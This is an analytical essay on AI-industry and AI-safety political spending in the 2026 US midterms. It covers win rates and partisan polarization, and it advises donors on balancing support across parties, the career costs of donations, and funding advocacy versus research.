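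President Trump's super PAC spent $471 million, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). That is about six times as much as all the AI super PACs spent together.

Much larger totals for AI groups usually count money raised rather than spent. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised by June, but only about $54 million spent. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's tracker shows $27.9 million in election spending by Leading the Future's side, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Some of the rest may have been unpaid pledges, and some probably went to staff and to non-profit advertising that does not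 count as election spending.

AI super PACs spent most of their election money early. According to Sledge, the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

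### What happened in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. One was in Kansas, where Democrats had last won a Senate race in 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

The table lists the main competitive races in which both the AI spender and the amount spent are known. The vote shares are from the morning after the election, so the final counts may differ slightly.

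| Candidate | Race | Spender | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network | $4.8M for | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Leading the Future network | $590,000 for | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future network | $509,000 for, in the primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
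| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against | Lost, as above |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Leading the Future network | $260,000 for | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | Public First network | $857,000 for | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Gabe Evans (R) | Colorado 8th | Public First network | $600,000 against | Lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
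| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | Public First network | $960,000 for, in the primary | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First network | $274,000 for | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Mike Rogers (R) | Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | About $1M for | Lost |
| Susan Collins (R) | Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for | Lost |
| Ashley Hinson (R) | Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for | Lost |

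Gage concludes that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, those of Graham, Flint and Buckhout. This is a little harsh, because Moskowitz won by only five points in a race that Sataua lists among the most competitive, and the network's money for Buckhout went to her primary campaign, which she won. Still, the network spent by far the most on Graham, who lost.

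Other Democrats who won with Public First's backing included Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Two more Republicans it backed, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer, lost in Texas. Ricketts, the exception among its Republicans, won with far more help from crypto. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

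### Why the win rates mislead

Each side has claimed success. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". All 11 candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost. Leading the Future did best in the primaries. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won and two had yet to face voters, according to CNBC.

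Public First's candidates had also won all their primaries by then, except for Bores. Both networks could have chosen strong candidates, but public support for their views cannot explain both sets of wins, because the networks want opposite laws.

Fairshake's high win rate owes much to its choice of races. A spokesman told a newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92 per cent. In White's breakdown, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side.

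A group can get a high win rate without affecting any race if it endorses candidates who are already likely to win. In 2024 the crypto advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates in races with published forecasts. Of these, 27 had at least a 90 per cent chance of winning, another five had at least 75 per cent, and seven had less. If their true chances averaged 95, 82 and 50 per cent respectively, the expected number of winners was about 33, or 85 per cent, even if the group spent nothing.

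White's *Election results* page sensibly counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or as leaning towards one party, and as safe or likely otherwise. Money in a safe seat may still buy goodwill. Ritchie Torres was the only Democrat whom pro-AI groups backed with more than $1 million. Forecasters rated his New York seat as solidly Democratic, so that money is best judged by what he does in Congress.

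Even the results of competitive races need careful interpretation in a wave year. Leading the Future and Public First backed 12 of the candidates named above, excluding Wiener, whose San Francisco seat no Republican was likely to win. A guess based only on party, that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose, would have been right about all of them except Ricketts.

The big party committees had the same experience. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) calculates how much of each group's spending backed winners in the general election:

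| Committee | Side | Spent in decided races | Share that backed winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinSenate | Democratic | $281.5M | 100% |
| House Majority PAC | Democratic | $275.8M | 91% |
| Senate Leadership Fund | Republican | $345.1M | 3% |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | Republican | $221.5M | 4% |

These committees spend mostly on close races, and in 2026 Democrats won nearly all of them. Differences in skill between Republican and Democratic strategists cannot explain a 20- or 30-fold gap in their results.

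This is why 11 for 11 is weak evidence. The two groups had only ten targets, because both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and the figure counts him twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans. In an ordinary year, if each had an even chance of losing, the probability that all nine would lose is 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 500. If the wave gave each a 90 per cent chance of losing without the attacks, the probability is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. If the attacks raised each one's chance of losing to 95 per cent, it is 63 per cent. Nine losses are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the attacks had this effect as if they had none. The true ratio is probably lower, since candidates in a wave tend to lose together.

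The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, so the wave does not explain his defeat. But one race is not enough to tell whether the attacks on him caused it.

The sums were also small. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, who lost by 3.3 points. That spending would have moved the margin by about 0.3 points at the earlier example's rate of half a point per $1 million, and by 1.3 points even at Gerber's much higher rate.

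Opponents of tech money can misuse win rates too. By the morning after the election, White had counted nine defeats for the crypto and AI side in 12 competitive races, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. Most of that, about $64 million, was crypto money in the Ohio race. White also treated Public First and Leading the Future as one industry, so Rutinel's victory counts as an industry success even though Leading the Future may not have welcomed it.

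Outside spending can look useless or powerful depending on whether one counts dollars or races. PaidForPolitics found that 44 per cent of outside money in the general election backed winners, but that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69 per cent. Neither figure accounts for how groups choose where to spend.

### Did legislators take note?

Leading the Future's threat failed to stop two important state laws. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a month after the network launched, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act a month after it named Bores, the bill's sponsor, as its first target. Both laws were weaker than earlier versions, so industry pressure may have had some effect. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 before Leading the Future existed, and companies were lobbying him anyway.

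Some candidates defied the industry and won. Abdul El-Sayed, who had proposed public ownership of AI companies, beat Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had been openly defiant over AI safety, won a state Senate contest in June. The threat did not frighten everyone, but these cases cannot show how many people it did frighten, because legislators can drop bills without anyone noticing. Neyman's contacts in Washington had reported some of that fear in April.

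The results should make the threat less frightening to members. In the earlier example, an attack reduced a member's chance of re-election by 10 points, so a 5 per cent risk of an attack reduced it by half a point. If members now think an attack would lower their chances by only 2 points, the same risk lowers them by a tenth of a point. Crypto's failure in Ohio should reduce their estimates further, because the industry spent more on that race than it ever had on any other, and Brown still returned to the Senate.

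However, Leading the Future still has money to make new threats. It told Politico that "2028 will show who actually cares" and that it was committed to several elections.

AI-sceptic groups have a different problem with deterrence. A threat changes politicians' behaviour only if they believe changing their position will protect them. Husted had welcomed data centres as Ohio's lieutenant governor. In the Senate, as opinion turned, he sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades the centres need. According to Rouhandeh, the sceptic groups still spent more against him than against anyone else. They may have had good reasons, since his seat was one of the closest in the Senate. But a Republican watching the race could reasonably conclude that moving towards the sceptics brings no protection.

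### When the money becomes a liability

Graham's campaign best supports the idea that AI money can hurt the candidate who receives it. She took over her brother Lindsey Graham's South Carolina Senate seat in July, after his death. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." By late October, according to Rouhandeh, pro-AI groups had spent more than three times as much supporting her as supporting any other candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and put up a website with that name. An outside group told voters in an advertisement that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". A late October poll had the race tied at 48 per cent, and Andrews won by 4.4 points.

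Voters sided against the data-centre industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against tech companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure probably overstates the issue's importance, because people often call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly. AI had ranked much lower in the Blue Rose Research survey of 39 issues.

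It is much less clear that Graham lost the seat because of the money. Republicans also lost in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists crypto money but no AI money. A backlash would have decided the race only if it lost Graham more than 4.4 points plus whatever she gained from the advertising. Andrews could also have used the nickname without the donations, since Graham had publicly defended data centres, though the money probably made the attack more believable. A good test would compare Graham's vote with those of other Republicans on the same South Carolina ballot.

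Moskowitz took Leading the Future's help and won, but he received far less of it and ran as a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats, so his victory does not show that AI money is harmless either. The risk to a candidate is probably greatest when the sum is large, the donor is easy to identify and the candidate already holds an unpopular position that the money seems to explain. Candidates backed by Public First could face a similar attack if opponents tied them to Anthropic, despite the restrictions on the company's gifts.

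In October, before the election results were known, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His remark deserves some weight because OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors. But Altman also had a reason to distance the company from unpopular spending, and he was giving his own judgement rather than measured results.

Leading the Future's spending is better evidence. On 26 October it had $34 million in hand and had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, with control of Congress at stake. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centre boom. The network's leaders may instead have thought that late spending would be wasted in a wave election, or that the money would be more useful in 2028. All three explanations fit the decision to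 hold back, but only Claypool's requires the money to have become a political liability.

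## Keeping support in both parties

The midterms gave supporters of AI safeguards many more allies in Congress, nearly all of them Democrats, but not enough to pass a law over the president's objection. The morning after the election, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even at the top of Hashim's range, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override one.

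Those votes will be hard to find if Republican politicians come to think that supporting AI rules means joining the other side.

### How an issue becomes partisan

Few voters have a settled opinion on how the government should regulate advanced AI models. On subjects like this, people take shortcuts, and the easiest is to look at where their party stands. Political scientists call this signal a "cue". Voters may follow their own party's cue or react against the other party's.

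Politicians are usually the first to make an issue partisan. If Democrats make AI safety a campaign theme, Republican voters hear about it mostly from Democrats, and Republican candidates can then gain by attacking it. Journalists cover the argument as a fight between the parties, which is easier to report than a dispute over computing thresholds. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) adds that voters choose news outlets that suit them, so each side hears mainly its own version. Donors can speed this up, because anyone can add up how much of a cause's money went to each party and describe the cause as belonging to the party that received more.

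American climate policy is the standard example of an issue that became partisan. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, cites Gallup polls on how many people worried "a great deal" about climate change. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) investigated what made Republicans more sceptical of climate science. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to measure how often news coverage carried cues from each party's politicians, among other features. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, tracked changes in these cues, especially the ones from Democrats. They interpret this as a backlash in which Republicans became more doubtful of the science after hearing Democrats embrace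 it.

Some other event could have moved both the coverage and the polls, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans. It strengthens the case that cues change opinions, but the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs, and may not be typical voters. Other researchers put more weight on the companies and conservative think tanks that paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the science. If Merkley and Stecula are even partly right, though, a sincere Democratic campaign for a good policy can reduce Republican support for that policy.

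Public opinion on AI may be as easy to move as opinion on climate change was, because even fewer people grew up with a view on AI models than with one on carbon dioxide. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no effect on their doubts about evolution. A likely reason is that many people learn what to think about evolution at home or in church, whereas few had a view on carbon dioxide before politicians offered them one.

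The partisan split made climate laws fragile. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, supported a cap on carbon emissions. In 2022 Democrats passed their largest climate law without a single Republican vote, and in July 2025 Republicans repealed many of its tax credits. Having the support of one party did not guarantee that party's attention either. According to *Conventional wisdom says climate change is a losing issue for Trump opponents* (Yoder, 2026), Democratic politicians who used to call climate change the defining crisis of the age now barely mention it. Voters who care about the climate can do little to punish them, because these voters have no other party to turn to.

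### Where the comparison fails

AI differs from climate in some ways that should help. The most important is that a Republican administration has moved towards oversight. Trump began his second term by scrapping Biden's AI rules, but *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that he took a more cautious line in June 2026, when he issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. A Republican member of Congress who wants companies to test their models can therefore claim to be following the president.

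The industry is also divided. Oil and coal companies shared an interest in selling more fuel, but AI companies and their executives have funded both sides of the argument over regulation. This denies opponents of regulation a united business lobby, but it also makes it easy for them to accuse its supporters of working for AI companies. Climate campaigners were rarely accused of working for Exxon. In a September column, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, Doescher (2026) wrote that Democrats had "marched in lockstep" behind the heads of the leading AI companies.

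Many Republican voters already distrust the AI industry. The local votes against data centres took place in ten states, according to Gage, and almost 20 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, which Trump has carried three times. Democrats alone probably could not have produced that result. But a voter who objects to a data centre's demand for electricity may have no opinion on whether its owner should publish a safety plan.

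### How divided the parties are now

A Pew Research Center survey in June 2025 found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew also found that 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats, probably in part because a Republican was president. Both results predate the AI campaigns of 2026, so the gap in concern may have widened since. NBC's exit poll does not show whether it has, because its figure for AI and data centres combines both parties.

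The best-known evidence of agreement in Congress is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. House Republicans had added the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed removing it after backing out of a compromise that would have shortened it to five years.

The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. The senators were also deciding only whether to block state laws, and many would disagree about what those laws should require. Broad agreement doesn't always last. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 on its conditions for joining a climate treaty, but the parties still split over climate.

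Preemption still divides Republicans. Governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected to overriding the states. Late in 2025, party leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and gave up. Trump then signed his order aimed at state laws. Most of the Republicans who resisted were defending states' rights, children or musicians, and said little about catastrophic risk. Donors can work with them against preemption but should not assume they would vote for SB 53.

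Trump's advisers disagreed over the June executive order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some wanted mandatory testing before release. David Sacks, who had left the White House but kept influence there, got a voluntary system with a 30-day testing window. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

The order's critics do not divide neatly by party either. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, has accused Trump of creating the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime" in near-total secrecy and without clear authority from Congress. That complaint more often comes from conservatives criticizing Democratic regulators. The accusation suggests that some of the disagreement is more about who should control AI companies, and whether Congress and the courts can check that power, than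 about whether anyone should control them.

AI came closest to the climate pattern in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Some House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay Congress's recess until it had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*). Sacks went further and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). In less than two weeks, voters had heard Democrats call for safeguards and the leader of the Republican Party dismiss the danger. By the end of the month, however, Trump had signed an "accord" on AI, so Republican voters got a mixed signal.

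### What Republicans learned from the midterms

Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that his party had lost ground on AI safety. He thinks Republicans should compete for the issue and could win it by 2028 if they wrote Trump's accord into law.

The accord is a presidential memorandum (Parks, 2026), separate from the June order and the national security memorandum. A future president could drop the accord as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order, and Spicer's plan would make that harder. Donors who like the plan should first check what any bill based on the accord would require of companies and who would enforce it, because Congress can put a voluntary promise into law and leave it voluntary.

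In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavy regulation but points out that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. Londono thinks this leaves room for a modest law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation.

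Spicer wants to win elections and Londono wants to limit regulation, but both expect a law that Republicans can accept. Spicer's case is stronger if AI lost his party votes, but the evidence for that is thin. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. More voters named other concerns, such as corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Hashim likewise wrote that this was not "the AI election".

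Spicer's argument could help AI safeguards even if he has misread the results, because politicians act on what they believe the results show. But Republicans may instead notice that the AI-sceptic groups attacked almost only Republicans, and conclude that AI safeguards are their opponents' cause.

### Does giving to both parties work?

The usual remedy is to fund supporters in both parties. Public First tried this with its separate super PACs, but far more of its Democrats than its Republicans won in November.

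In a wave year, a balanced list of candidates can produce an unbalanced group of winners, so such a result does not show that backing both parties fails. A donor can reduce this risk by supporting candidates in safer seats. Suppose a Republican in a competitive seat has a 60 per cent chance of winning in a normal year and 20 per cent in a Democratic wave. A donor who backed five such candidates could expect three winners in a normal year but only one in a wave. If the donor had instead helped five allies win primaries in safe Republican seats, where their chances might fall only from 98 to 90 per cent, the expected number of winners would drop from 4.9 to 4.5.

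Safe seats have another advantage for donors who care which party runs Congress. Funding a Republican in a close general election may help elect a Speaker who blocks AI rules, whereas funding one in a safe seat's primary does not affect which party controls the House.

Public First's network divided its money between the parties less evenly than its list of candidates suggests. It spent about $15 million on Alex Bores, a Democrat, while its recorded spending on Ricketts and two other Republicans, Scott Singer and Rhett Marques, comes to about $2.1 million. The network was responding to Leading the Future, which had attacked Bores first, but a Republican looking at the totals would still see a mostly Democratic operation.

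In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project could be more useful than backing individual candidates because it tries to change what Republican politicians hear from their own side. In Merkley and Stecula's terms, a Republican governor who explains why AI models need testing gives Republicans a cue from their own party, while the same speech from a Democrat may push them away.

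Tomorrow Together took the opposite approach and targeted only Republicans. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group was putting $2.5 million into advertisements against two senators, Jon Husted and Roger Marshall. Guardrails Alliance also opposed one Democrat, which at least gave Democrats some reason to worry about their own records.

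An openly Democratic group can say plainly whom voters should blame. It can also promise Democratic leaders an issue that helps them win, which may persuade them to give an AI bill time on the floor. But its advertisements are the kind of Democratic cue that Merkley and Stecula connect with a backlash, and if Republicans win the House back, the group will have few allies among the new committee chairs.

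### The argument among donors

Donors who worry about AI disagree about whether to support Democrats openly. One side thinks the condition of American democracy matters too much for donors to stay neutral. An AI law does little good if a president can ignore the courts that enforce it or fill the agency that administers it with loyalists. A government with few checks on its power might also misuse advanced AI more readily than a company would. On this view, donors who give to both parties to protect AI policy are helping to weaken the political system that all policy depends on.

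The October 2020 Effective Altruism Forum post *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* argued that Trump had wrecked agreement between the parties on global health and on preparing for natural or engineered epidemics. It said AI safety would probably suffer the same fate if he stayed in power, even if its supporters avoided party politics. It also cited the civil rights, anti-apartheid and gun rights movements as highly political movements that achieved a great deal. The post proposed that a panel review candidates one by one, weighing the risk of harm to the effective altruism movement against the good each could do.

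The forecast about AI has turned out half right. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI, but he also signed the June order and the accord.

Others think partisan giving of any kind puts AI policy at risk. A commenter on the 2020 post said that joining a party battle would be like a surgeon trading scalpels for machine guns. The movement had only a few thousand people, and many were trying to enter technical government jobs where they could improve policy without starting a political fight. The commenter worried that a quiet bill on long-term security, which both parties might have passed, could become a target because of who supported it. Another commenter feared that people who disagreed with the movement's politics would leave, making it more one-sided and driving out others. The movement already had very few members on the right.

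The movements in the first side's list had millions of members who could vote, march or boycott, and they could withstand powerful enemies. AI safety donors have money and experts, and the experts are useful mainly to officials who trust them. This difference supports the second side.

How long a law needs to last also matters. Suppose a law that only Democrats support has a 50 per cent chance of passing and a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next change of government, while a law with support in both parties has a 30 per cent chance of passing and a 90 per cent chance of surviving. The chance of getting a lasting law is then almost the same, at 25 per cent for the first and 27 per cent for the second. Donors who expect the greatest danger within three or four years should care less about survival, so they may prefer the Democratic law. However, Trump is in office until January 2029, and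 such a law would need his signature or dozens of Republican votes, so its chance of passing before then is far below 50 per cent.

Donors can also separate the two causes. Someone who wants to defend the courts and fair elections can give to candidates and groups for that reason and keep AI out of the appeal. Journalists may still connect the gifts, but the candidates will not be campaigning as the AI safety movement's choice.

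### Donation records and government jobs

Individual donors face a smaller version of the same problem, because officials who fill government jobs can look up who gave to a candidate.

In a preface to *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) thinks that for almost everyone the good done by a large gift strongly outweighs the personal downsides. He advises people who have never given to Democrats, and who really might work in a Republican administration, to think before making a first gift to them. He suggests that anyone planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 consider giving either nothing or more than $1,000, because a small gift puts the donor's name on the record while doing little for the candidate.

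Stein-Perlman did not write the post itself. Its author, a technical person who consulted about seven people in policy, says the risk depends on the kind of job:

- **Political appointees.** There are about 4,000 of them, including agency heads and White House advisers, and very few work on AI. The White House screens them for loyalty. The author heard of one person who lost a fairly important post over a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier.
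- **Ordinary civil servants.** There are about 2.4 million. The law forbids hiring them on political grounds, but the author suspects that the Trump administration sometimes does so, and guesses that giving Democrats more than $10,000 makes such a job about 20 per cent harder to get.
- **A new class of about 50,000 civil servants.** They have weaker protection against political screening.

Research supports the distinction between the first two groups. According to Kellogg Insight's *Civil Servants Often Work for Administrations They Disagree with Politically*, the number of Republican appointees rose by an average of 504 per cent when Republicans took power, and the number of Democratic appointees rose by 152 per cent when Democrats did. The party mix among career civil servants hardly changed over 22 years. The data predate Trump's second term, so they don't show whether the protection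 still holds.

For most people, a large gift to Democrats only slightly lowers the chance of working in the civil service under a Republican president. Suppose a researcher has a 10 per cent chance of ever applying for such a job and, if they apply, a 30 per cent chance of getting it. If the gift reduces that 30 per cent to 24 per cent, the overall chance of working there falls from 3 to 2.4 per cent.

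The post therefore asks only the best candidates for such jobs, roughly the top 5 per cent of technical people, to refrain from donating, and it includes a quiz to identify them. A security clearance adds four points, and recent gifts to Democrats lower the score. The post advises anyone who scores 11 or more not to give to Democrats. It also says that people who are seriously considering a policy career and would work for Republicans should generally give nothing. The quiz is crude, as the author admits, but it makes people estimate their chances of entering government instead of just keeping their options open.

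Giving to both parties does not solve the problem. The post's author thinks that someone who has given to the wrong party would need to tell a convincing story about a change of heart and give about five times as much to the other party. A commenter hoped that gifts to both parties would look less suspicious if enough AI safety donors made them. Another replied that most people in politics care more about party loyalty than about any one issue, so giving to both would never become common enough.

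*Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, by DanielFilan (2025), reports that people in AI governance had ruled themselves out of jobs by donating under $10. One reader suggested exceptions for people who had already given to the same party or publicly criticised the other one. Another feared that employers who want to appear non-partisan might avoid hiring several people who had all given to the same side.

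The main objection to this advice is that people will use it as an excuse not to donate. A commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* argued that people far overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially within three years. If everyone who understands AI avoids political donations to protect their chances at a job they never take, candidates who support safeguards will face hostile super PACs with little help. The career post itself says that refusing to give for fear of a loyalty test could amount to giving in to blackmail.

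Others think the advice is too relaxed. A single lost appointment could matter more than many contributions if the executive branch has much more power over AI than Congress does, or if a crisis leads the government to hire AI experts quickly without relaxing its political tests. The author expects the government would relax those tests, and notes that the Manhattan Project hired Robert Oppenheimer despite his known ties to communists.

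Donors who want privacy can still give to a 501(c)(4), but giving to a candidate through a friend to hide one's name is a crime.

### Choosing an approach

Donors who want to keep support in both parties have four main options, and each can fail in a way they can watch for.

| Approach | Best suited to | Main weakness | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance gifts by party | Donors who can find Republicans with a real record on AI | A wave can remove one side's winners | The list of names is balanced but most of the money goes to one party |
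| Advertise on the issue only | Advocacy groups whose policy is popular with both parties' voters | Praise for a legislator can look like campaigning | The advertisements run mainly in one party's close races, or stop after election day |
| Keep research and campaigns in separate organisations | Large donors who want to fund both | Opponents can trace both to the same donor | Republican offices stop inviting the think tank after a related group attacks a Republican |
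| Stay out of elections | Foundations, think tanks and people who may want government jobs | Others decide what the public hears about the issue | Bills lose their Republican sponsors anyway |

Donors easily confuse legal independence with a reputation for independence. Even if a charity and a super PAC have different boards, offices and bank accounts, a hostile staffer will still ask who pays for both. A donor who funds a think tank that works with Republicans should, where possible, let someone else pay for advertisements against Republicans.

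Donors who stay out of elections can still pay for cues from people a party trusts. They can fund a conservative think tank's work on AI security or help a Republican state legislator find an expert witness. This kind of help is cheap and, unlike a campaign advertisement, does not require a candidate to lose.

Polls are too slow to rely on as a warning of a partisan split. The gap between the parties on climate widened by about two points a year. If a poll interviews 500 Republicans and 500 Democrats, chance alone can change the gap by nearly nine points from one poll to the next, so a donor might need more than four years to be sure of a similar trend on AI. Sponsorship of bills can change much faster. If a bill had eight Republican sponsors in the last Congress and has two in this one, donors should call the six who are no longer sponsors and ask why, allowing for any who lost their seats.

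## Dividing a budget and checking what it achieved

Donors dividing a budget need to know what the next dollar would do at each organisation, given what other people already fund. Another $100,000 may only add to the reserves of an excellent think tank that already has all the money it can use, but it could make a big difference to an average lobbying group that is about to lose its only lobbyist.

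A gift can also crowd out someone else's. If there is a 40 per cent chance that Coefficient Giving would have covered a group's shortfall anyway, a $100,000 gift adds an expected $60,000 to the group's budget and frees an expected $40,000 for Coefficient's next-best grant. The freed money is worth more to a donor who thinks well of Coefficient's other choices.

### Does research get too much of the money?

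Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws until its money ran out in 2025. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and argues that the ratio is backwards. On this view, researchers already understand why companies are tempted to release models too early, and only political pressure will change those incentives.

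The post answers three arguments for waiting: that the policies might be wrong, that nobody knows how to advocate for them, and that the field has too few experienced political people. Green-Lowe replies that requiring developers to get a second opinion before they release a billion-dollar model is very likely to help, and that money and effort can recruit good advocates, whereas more papers would not produce any.

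Another former employee of the group searched public grant lists and found that less than 2 per cent of AI safety money went to direct advocacy. Their best guess, allowing for unlisted gifts, was 2.5 per cent, or about $20 million of $800 million a year. The AI safety totals include technical research, so advocacy's share of policy money alone would be several times higher.

Critics also suspect the grantmakers of favouring people like themselves. Five large funders together employed the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political advocates, according to a rough count in June 2025. This imbalance could bias their decisions, but it does not show that any particular decision was wrong.

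When Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, it praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and its lobbying record. It also said that it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4)s because money for them was scarce. Poor research usually just wastes money, but other funders worry that poor advocates can do harm by making an issue partisan, helping to pass a bad law, or using up the little attention that Congress has to give. Green-Lowe guesses that the average congressional staffer can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI.

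One reader objected that few people are good at both AI research and advocacy, but accepted that this mattered less after Green-Lowe explained that the comparison was with policy research. Another said that working with the Biden administration had been enough to turn Republicans against AI rules. Green-Lowe answered that Republican staff were still open to the subject in 2025 and that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties.

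The most practical warning for small donors was that if every large funder has rejected a group, those funders may know something bad about it that they won't say in public (adverse selection). The Center for AI Policy's former staff member conceded that it hired too quickly and that two of its founding team left early.

The critics were probably right that lobbying was short of money in 2025, but a staffing ratio is not proof, because ten lobbyists can use the same good report. The shortage has since eased. Public First Action says it has raised $80 million, four times the earlier estimate for a whole year of direct advocacy, though some of the $80 million pays for elections. Money is now probably scarcer for drafting bills and for lobbyists both parties trust than for advertising.

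It may also be scarce for groups with a different strategy. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how the main safety groups opposed a draft bill in mid-2026 that would have turned the strictest state AI laws into federal law and, in exchange, overridden many other state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill. Donors who thought the trade worthwhile had almost nobody to fund. Leicht, who liked the draft, wants many separate groups that speak to different factions in both parties. The counterargument is that a divided movement may be too weak to pass anything, and that Democrats, who are the most likely to regulate, cannot ignore the unions and child-safety groups that dislike such trades.

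### What small and large donors do best

Donors have a comparative advantage in giving that others find difficult or impossible. For individuals, that is hard money, because foundations cannot give it and the legal caps on it apply to billionaires too.

Even politicians in safe seats want hard money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, they can pass it to colleagues or the party and earn goodwill that later helps them win leadership posts. Hard money is therefore useful to a legislator who wants to chair the committee that writes AI bills.

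Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that Anthropic employees were giving directly to campaigns at an unusual rate. A reader objected that $880,000 of hard money could not match the $25 million that super PACs had spent unless it was about 20 times as efficient (the exact figure is 28). That is a fair point about which side has more influence overall. But a donor with $3,500 only needs to know whether another $3,500 would do more in a campaign than elsewhere, and comparing the two totals does not answer that.

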